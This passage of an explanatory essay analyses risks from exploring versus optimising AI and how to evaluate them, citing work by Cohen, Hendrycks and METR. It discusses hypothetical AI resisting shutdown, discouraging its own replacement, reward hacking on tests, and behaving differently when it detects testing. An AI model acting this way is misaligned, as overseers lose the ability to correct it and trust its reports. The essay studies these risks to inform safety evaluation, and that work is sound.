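1. The AI presses the button a few times, gets nothing good, and never presses it again.
2. A computer could simulate a world that matches everything the AI has seen so far but pays the maximum reward for ever after one more press.
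3. In that world, an AI that never presses again falls short of the best possible value for ever, which breaks the guarantee. No Heaven ensures that there is a real shortfall, since the AI isn't already earning nearly the maximum.
4. The AI must therefore press the button again, and the same argument applies after every later press. It has to press infinitely often.
5. If each press has at least a probability ε of destroying the AI, its chance of surviving n presses is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

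If ε is 1%, the AI has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The argument applies to every plan a computer could follow, in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to become optimal on average. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never found out, accepting that he might miss something wonderful for the rest of his life.

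The theorem covers any event, including a fire that kills the laboratory's staff. An agent with this guarantee would eventually cause that fire unless it lost the power to do so.

These agents must try everything to meet the guarantee, so the result doesn't apply to explorers without it. Hutter's AIXI has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. In one example, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 at each step or try an option that pays nothing until an unknown date, which may never come, and 1 afterwards. At the start, trying the option once has an expected value of 0.5875, so it is worth the risk. If the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does better to keep taking 0.5.

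An agent that maximises information gain has no such guarantee either. It has a reason to avoid explosions it can foresee, because it can learn nothing more from a destroyed laboratory. The theorem also doesn't specify how soon disaster comes, so a machine that explored very rarely might last for centuries. It does show that "never stop exploring anything" is a bad specification for a machine that can break things permanently.

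### Dangerous discoveries

An explorer can do harm without taking any risks if it finds something that people misuse. An AI that looks for unusual solvents might come across a nerve agent. An optimiser that maximises a battery's charge cycles could find one too, but would keep it only if it made a good battery. A novelty search might keep the nerve agent because it is unusual. MAP-Elites could be worse, because if toxicity were one of its grid's properties, it would keep the best recipe it found at each level of toxicity, including the highest.

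Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the problem of control by imagining two societies that want the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share every finding, including better ways to make biological weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and whom they may tell, which seems likely to slow progress badly. Nobody knows how to design a system of innovation with the benefits of the open society but without its side effects.

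They propose a test called selective discovery. Researchers would give MAP-Elites one list of cells to fill with good candidates and another list of cells in which it must never find one. This is harder than filtering the results afterwards, because the search has to avoid the forbidden cells without evaluating what lies in them. It might manage this by learning how the cells relate. For example, if poisonous recipes tend to have poisonous descendants, the search could stop building on a lineage before it became dangerous. It would then miss any harmless discoveries further along that lineage.

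### What persists and spreads

In Tierra, the only way for a program to persist was to get itself copied, and parasites evolved although nobody had asked for them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects similar pressures to shape AI in general. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which together are enough for natural selection:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
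- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI seems to meet all three conditions. Companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers. People abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

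He argues that selection of this kind tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others. The system need not intend to be selfish. A male lion that kills another male's cubs has no plan to spread his genes, but the killing helps spread them. In business, one company might instruct its AI never to break the law, while a rival instructs its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options and may earn more, so other firms copy the rival.

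A trait that gives agents a small advantage in being copied can spread through a whole population. Suppose 1% of agents discourage their users from replacing them, and each therefore leaves 10% more copies per generation than the others. After 50 generations they make up about 54% of the population, and after 100 generations more than 99%. Hendrycks thinks many generations of AI could pass within minutes.

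Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions set out by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest biological cases, changes are small and unplanned, and offspring inherit them only from their parents. AI engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors. Above all, they can foresee some of the effects and choose what to keep. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI with domesticated animals. Breeders can select intensely and still produce docile dogs because they select for docility.

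There is good evidence that such selection works. Ecoffet and colleagues mention an experiment that bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. They also mention interventions in nature that went badly, including the "killer bees" that came from an attempt to increase honey production.

Domestication works only if the breeder can observe the trait that matters. Someone who wants a gentle dog can see whether it bites. But Hendrycks notes that an AI could spread by merely *appearing* useful, and a manager who reads its polished reports may not be able to tell whether it is. Customers also select for what suits them, which may be bad for everyone else. Boudry and Friederich's argument is stronger where people closely inspect the AI they keep, but Hendrycks could still be right in a hurried market with superficial checks.

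How much this threatens an explorer depends on what determines which candidates survive. A novelty search run by the battery company keeps recipes because they differ from earlier ones, so being good at getting copied doesn't help a recipe survive. A population of agents that copied themselves and remained wherever nobody deleted them would be much more like Tierra. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs would pose a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing without human supervision. In a forum post also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry describes Friederich as much more worried about AI than he is, so their agreement carries some weight.

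### Does an explorer need resources and survival?

An agent can usually learn more about whatever interests it with better instruments, more computing power and more time, so the argument that different goals make the same means useful seems to apply to curiosity too. Suppose an AI learns one bit a day and values each day's learning 1% less than the previous day's. If it runs forever, its learning is worth 100 bits to it today. If the company running it will switch it off after 100 days, its learning is worth only about 63 bits. An AI that planned to learn as much as possible would have a reason to prevent the shutdown.

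Some explorers have less reason to resist shutdown. An AI whose only goal is to learn four particular bits, and which will have learned them by Friday, loses nothing if the company switches it off on Saturday. Novelty search makes no plans, and nothing in the procedure works to restart the program when somebody stops it. A trained model might also habitually try unfamiliar things without planning how to secure more of them. The danger requires an explorer that plans ahead, can act on its plans, and cares enough about future learning to do so.

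In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argues that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. This is a good objection to inferring a desire for survival from intelligence alone. It is weaker when developers have deliberately built an AI to maximise what it learns, since such an AI would already have a motive.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. For example, the land that feeds a city could hold computers or telescopes instead. The conclusion follows if the AI does put truth above everything else and is powerful enough to take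 the land, but not if it is curious and also cares about other things, or if it can learn plenty with what people give it.

### Would a curious AI protect us?

Schmidhuber, who developed the theory of compression progress, expects curious AIs to find life interesting. Living things are full of patterns that an AI could learn to describe more briefly, so they should be a rich source of reward. Elon Musk made a similar case in 2023 for his new company, xAI. He said a maximally curious AI trying to understand the universe would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred making an AI curious to programming it with morality, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use and because he feared the AI could easily flip to the opposite morality.

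The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity is usually bad for the flies. He argued that a curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then study simulations that use few resources.

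Curiosity can also run out. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and went back to less pleasant experiments. Schmidhuber's theory implies the same thing, because fully compressed data is boring. If an AI needed a thousand years to understand human society, curiosity would give it a reason to preserve something worth studying for only that long.

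Musk's comparison of humanity with Mars is also too weak a test. Curiosity would protect us only if the AI found humanity more interesting than anything it could make from the same matter, and a barren planet is the least interesting alternative. Alexander suggests intelligent lizard-people as a stronger one. After centuries of studying humans, the AI might well learn more from a new species.

Alexander also suggests that an AI might replace people with random noise if its measure of curiosity favours complexity. That depends on the measure, and Schmidhuber's agent wouldn't pursue noise for long. But Alexander claims more generally that something dull will score extremely well on most formal definitions of curiosity, and the trick of compressing pseudorandom numbers is an example. An agent that used this trick could collect as much reward as it liked without people, and would have a use for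 the computers that could replace them.

Someone could defend Musk by arguing that people keep inventing things, so an AI might always have something new to learn from them, and simulating them well enough to replace them might take more resources than leaving them alone. An AI that interfered too much would also spoil what it was studying, as an anthropologist might by handing out smartphones in a remote village. This is probably the best argument that curiosity would protect us, but it depends on whether people would keep surprising a mind far more capable than theirs. It also gives the AI no reason to help anyone, since curing a disease would disturb the subject too.

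Even if curiosity would protect us, developers would have to give the AI the right kind. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different desires would produce it. Alexander imagines an AI that excavates Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could get that knowledge by emptying the solar system. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children make the world more complicated. The LessWrong post *Maximal Curiousity is not Useful* argues that making an AI maximally curious is about as hard as giving it good values, and wouldn't lead to a good outcome anyway.

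xAI's own experience shows some of the difficulty. As If Anyone Builds It recounts, the company instructed its Grok model not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and the model then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is evidence that an instruction to follow the facts doesn't reliably produce an AI that does so. It tells us little about how a truly curious AI would treat people.

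Alexander sees little evidence for Musk's other worry, that training an AI to be moral could flip it into being the opposite. When he wrote, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Nazis, and it refused to do so. He adds that if such flips were common, a maximally curious AI would also be at risk, and might come to prefer dull things like moon dust to interesting ones like cities.

Alexander thinks developers should first get AIs to follow orders. Someone with an obedient AI can tell it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it begins dissecting people, whereas an AI that is curious above all else may not stop. Obedience is also dangerous because it gives power to whoever issues the orders, but it leaves people a chance to correct mistakes. Alexander has no objection to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as its curiosity isn't our only protection. If the AI also cares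 about people, that concern protects them rather than its curiosity, and somebody still has to decide what the concern should include.

### Safer exploration and what it costs

Sheth and colleagues suggest making an explorer safer by allowing only behaviour within some distance of known safe examples. The battery company could choose ten trusted solvents and permit only small variations on them. This would rule out most surprises, including a safe new family of solvents unlike the ten. If the company adds each new safe recipe to the list, the AI can move much further from the original ten in small steps, but safety then depends on every test along the way.

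Another form of bounded exploration allows only actions that the agent can probably reverse. This works well for a robot in a maze but badly for chemistry, where finding out whether a sample burns often requires burning it. The company would have to permit small irreversible losses, such as a drop of solvent, while forbidding large ones.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a person. Mentee makes most decisions using what it already knows, but sometimes lets the mentor choose the next actions, more often when it expects to learn a lot from the result. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, provided that it doesn't keep planning further and further ahead. In a simple simulation with a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing agents with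 the stronger guarantee.

With Mentee, the company gives up the guarantee of finding the best course of action. If no chemist would ever try a certain salt, Mentee may never learn that it works. The mentor must also be trustworthy, since a reckless one would explore recklessly. A less restrictive method lets the agent explore freely while a person blocks dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if the person can recognise the danger, but they doubt that people always can in complicated environments. For example, a chemist might never think of trying some strange forty-step procedure, and might also fail to see that step 39 is about to cause an explosion.

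A company can also limit how fast new things appear. Sheth and colleagues call this a complexity or novelty budget, which caps how much each artifact may differ from the last. This gives people time to understand one artifact before the next arrives, but it also delays useful discoveries, so patients might wait longer for a cure.

Continuous review allows a faster pace. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 recipes a day, about 1 in 10,000 recipes is dangerous, and the chemists can examine 50 a day. An automatic screen checks every recipe and passes suspicious ones to the chemists. If it catches 90% of the dangerous recipes and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, the chemists get about 20 a day. But the AI produces about 36 dangerous recipes a year, so three or four will get past the screen. A stricter screen would miss fewer dangerous recipes but flag more harmless ones, and it would tend to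 flag the strangest recipes, which are often the ones an explorer is meant to find.

The screen also has to keep learning, because it is most likely to misjudge recipes unlike any it has seen. Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that develop alongside the system, possibly as explorers themselves. These could search for unusual failures that a person would never think to test, as researchers already do when they generate varied hostile prompts for language models. But if the overseer and the explorer use the same underlying model, they may share the same blind spots. People could judge the results themselves, but Ecoffet and colleagues warn that human guidance can make a large search too expensive to run. They propose training models of human preferences to judge some of the results, which brings back the problem that a search may find things the model rates highly and people don't like.

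The company can let its AI explore freely in a simulation, where an explosion harms no one, and test only a few recipes in the laboratory. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from this move from simulation to laboratory, because a recipe that is safe in simulation may not be safe in a real cell. They suggest practising the move with two simulators, a rough one for the search and a more accurate one that stands in for reality. They also suggest stopping a search partway, making several copies, and running each with different random choices. If the copies kept arriving at similar recipes, the company would have some idea of what to prepare for. If they diverged, it would have to test each copy's recipes separately.

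## Which capabilities matter under each picture, and how are they measured?

Before the battery company lets its AI work unsupervised, it will want to test what the AI can do. If the AI may be an optimiser with a slightly wrong objective, the company should worry about anything that helps it carry out a plan:

- planning over long periods
- persistence when a supplier fails or a manager objects
- awareness of its own situation, such as who can switch it off and whether it is currently under test
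- influence over people and computer systems, since most plans depend on both

An explorer can do harm without a plan, through what it discovers and what it turns into. The company should then test other abilities:

- learning how an unfamiliar setting works
- posing its own problems
- producing results that are new and hold up
- changing its own code, tools or memory, which could give it abilities it lacked on the day of the test

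The two lists of capabilities overlap in practice. An optimiser also has to learn unfamiliar settings, and an explorer has reason to resist shutdown only if it plans ahead. Having an ability is different from tending to use it, so the tests of goal-directedness described earlier try to separate the two.

### How long a task can it finish?

The best-known measure of long planning is the time horizon, which the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

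METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to do most of them against the clock. It runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to length. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

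where t is the time a person needs, h is the AI's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the AI completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. METR has in mind long tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

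METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes a METR figure of "at least" 16 hours for the later Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take 16 hours. With β = 1, the curve gives a horizon of 64 hours for an AI that completes eight of them and 144 hours for one that completes nine. Completing one more task more than doubles the estimate, so the test can show that the horizon is long but can't measure its length precisely.

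*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently they have doubled about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. Growth was similarly exponential there, but the horizons differed in length, so a 12-hour horizon in software doesn't mean a 12-hour horizon in chemistry.

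The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. A high score is good evidence that an AI can plan and fix its mistakes, but weak evidence about whether it would keep pursuing a goal when people try to stop it, because nobody in these tasks cancels the project halfway.

METR also searches the runs for reward hacks, in which the AI gets the score without doing the task, and corrects the scores. Someone worried about optimisers should check how often this happens at each task length, because an AI with a 12-hour horizon that cheats whenever a task is hard to do honestly could be more dangerous than one with a 20-hour horizon that reports its failures.

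### Can it find something new that holds up?

One of the clearest measures for explorers is a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which the research institute Epoch AI introduced in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, chose the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

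The AI has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so a computer can check the answer. It gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of mathematics papers.

On September 1, 2026, Epoch AI published results for five models, along with those of further attempts with GPT-6 Astra that used larger budgets and different set-ups:

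| Test | Model | Solved | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 (3%) | About $20,000 |
| Fixed budget | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 each | — |
| All attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 5 of 68 | Over $220,000 |

Astra's official score is 3% because the extra attempts didn't follow the fixed rules, but those attempts show how much the outcome can vary. Astra disproved one statement in all six attempts, once for only $47, but it proved two others in just one attempt out of three. A single attempt per problem therefore gives a rough estimate of what a model can do.

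Requiring a Lean proof also affects the score, because an AI might find the key idea but run out of money before it finishes writing the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, its argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that had to be built up first.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from the mass of proofs that OpenAI released that month. The September score therefore seems to measure what $300 buys more than the limits of the technology. The published solutions also create a problem for future tests, because new models may learn them in training. Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends, but this will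 shrink the set.

FrontierMath Erdős is a good test of one ability an explorer needs, which is finding results that are both new and correct. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, and Lean checks them. But Bloom chose the problems, and each has a fixed target that an optimiser could pursue just as well as an explorer. The test also doesn't measure whether a mathematician could learn anything from the proof, which is half of what Hughes and colleagues mean by open-endedness.

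Tests of an AI's ability to choose its own problems are much less developed. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If the score counts agreement, an AI would lose points for having a better idea than the researcher. A stricter test would carry out both suggestions and compare the results. For learning an unfamiliar setting, the games of ARC-AGI-3 remain a better test than either.

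### How much AI research does AI do?

The ability to improve AI could matter under both pictures, because an optimiser might become better at reaching its goal and an explorer might change in ways that nobody tested. The most detailed measurements of this ability come from AI companies, and they describe how the companies use their models more than what the models could do alone.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses this term for an AI that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics.

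By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures running time, so a day spent on a useless experiment counts as much as a day that produces a discovery. OpenAI reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. The agents look more like fast assistants for assigned tasks than systems that choose their own direction.

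Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without anyone involved. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Raj's *AI is now building AI* adds that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

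Anthropic built the index from internal documents and messages, which outsiders can't inspect. The rating also combines what the AI can do with how much people trust it to do. If managers checked its work less closely, the rating could rise without any change in the model.

Self-reports about speed are even harder to interpret, and METR (2026) warns that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable. In METR's early 2025 study, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a follow-up, the developers who returned took an estimated 18% less time, but the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real benefit could be larger, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out.

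METR later spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, which included unreleased models. Its report of November 5, 2026 found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

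This is better evidence than either company's own index, because outsiders chose how to analyse the data and looked at results as well as activity. But the benchmark favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on tasks that are harder to check. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying that it could help other developers speed up. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual staff do.

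### What counts as too capable?

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. In its 2025 version, one sign of Critical self-improvement was AI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has levels for accelerating AI research. In 2025 the company added levels for "instrumental reasoning", the first of which concerns a model with enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control.

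An AI's influence over computer systems and awareness of its own situation are capabilities that matter under the optimiser picture. Self-improvement belongs more to the explorer picture, although the thresholds measure how fast AI improves, not whether it becomes something its developers didn't expect. None of these thresholds covers an AI's ability to pose its own problems.

Anthropic's policy has changed more in form. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, describes a flexible plan that depends on the company making a strong argument for safety, with a public risk report every three to six months. The policy still includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who wrote after METR's November report that this threshold seemed to have been crossed already.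 That is her reading of the policy, not a finding by Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised to publish the company's own assessment.

Such a threshold can be hard to apply. In an earlier risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the model had done so well on the autonomy tests that they could no longer rule anything out, so the finding about its abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's original review (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

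That report also didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. A threshold set for one model can go out of date when the next is released, even if the first test was sound. Regular reports reduce this problem but can still lag behind. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated how much progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

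The companies have begun to assess more than the finished model. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Anthropic passes every action of its internal research agents through a monitor, and a second system later reviews the records for problems that may develop gradually across many agents. METR (2025) proposed going further by assessing the risk from each company as a whole. But a threshold for a model's abilities still doesn't account for changes to its memory, tools and archive when the model itself stays the same.

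### A month after the test

Suppose the electrolyte AI passes all its tests, and the company then runs it day and night for a month. The AI keeps notes, adds every recipe to an archive and writes small programs to help with later work. The numbers inside the model never change, but by the end of the month it is reading thousands of pages that didn't exist when the company tested it.

| Test at the start | What it could miss by day 30 |
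|---|---|
| Time horizon | Whether the AI still follows an instruction from day 1, and what it does when someone cancels a long job |
| FrontierMath Erdős | What it works on when nobody supplies the problem, and whether its archive leads it somewhere dangerous |
| Unfamiliar games | Whether it keeps learning once it has formed habits and written them down |
| Goal-directedness and shutdown tests | Whether a month of its own notes has given it a new aim, or something it doesn't want to lose |
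| Share of research that AI leads | Whether the research is going in a direction anyone wants |

The length of the run is a problem even if the notes do no harm. Suppose the AI had a 1% chance of a serious mistake in each hour, and the company tested it in 300 separate one-hour trials. It would get through all 300 without a mistake about 5% of the time, so a perfect record doesn't quite rule out a risk that high. Over the 720 hours of the month, its chance of avoiding a serious mistake would be

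0.99^720 ≈ 0.07%

The calculation assumes the risk stays the same. An archive could lower the risk if the AI records its mistakes and avoids them, or raise it if one bad entry becomes the basis for hundreds of others. A test that starts every trial with an empty memory can't measure either effect. A safety certificate that covers April's recipe but not December's has the same weakness.

The company could save a copy of the whole system every week, including its memory, archive and programs, and repeat the original tests on the copy in a closed environment. It should also test the copy with the archive removed. If the AI leaves its off switch alone in all 300 trials on day 1, in 280 of 300 on day 28, and in 299 of 300 on day 28 without the archive, something in the archive has probably changed its behaviour. This would be worth knowing whether the archive had given the AI a goal or merely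 led it to explore in a strange direction.

Another experiment would help distinguish the two pictures. The company tells a copy of the AI that it has cancelled the battery project and no longer needs any work done. An AI that only pursued assigned tasks should stop. One with a lasting goal of making better batteries should look for a way to continue, perhaps by arguing for the project or moving its recipes elsewhere. An explorer should stay just as interested in the odd solid it found last week, because it never cared about the battery. The company would have to repeat this with different projects, since a single response could be a habit.

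An evaluation also needs to measure the people and programs that supervise the AI. Evaluators could plant 100 known problems in the AI's output on day 1, and another 100 in the style of its latest work on day 28. If the supervisors catch 95 the first time and 60 the second, they are not keeping up with the AI. The supervisors could also study the first two weeks of recipes and try to predict which later ones will be dangerous. If their predictions improved with more study, that would show they were keeping up, even if each recipe surprised them.

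The company can get the remaining measurements from records of the live run: how much computing power the AI uses, which accounts and equipment it can reach, and how often it edits the files that govern its own behaviour. An unexplained rise in any of these would be a warning under either picture, because an optimiser and a forward-looking explorer can both make use of more resources. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) took a related approach. It analysed millions of real interactions and found that Anthropic's programming agent was working for longer without human involvement.

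An AI with good awareness of its situation may recognise a copy's closed environment and behave differently there, which could make all the tests on copies less reliable. The company can check for this by occasionally cancelling a real job it can do without and comparing the AI's response with the copy's.
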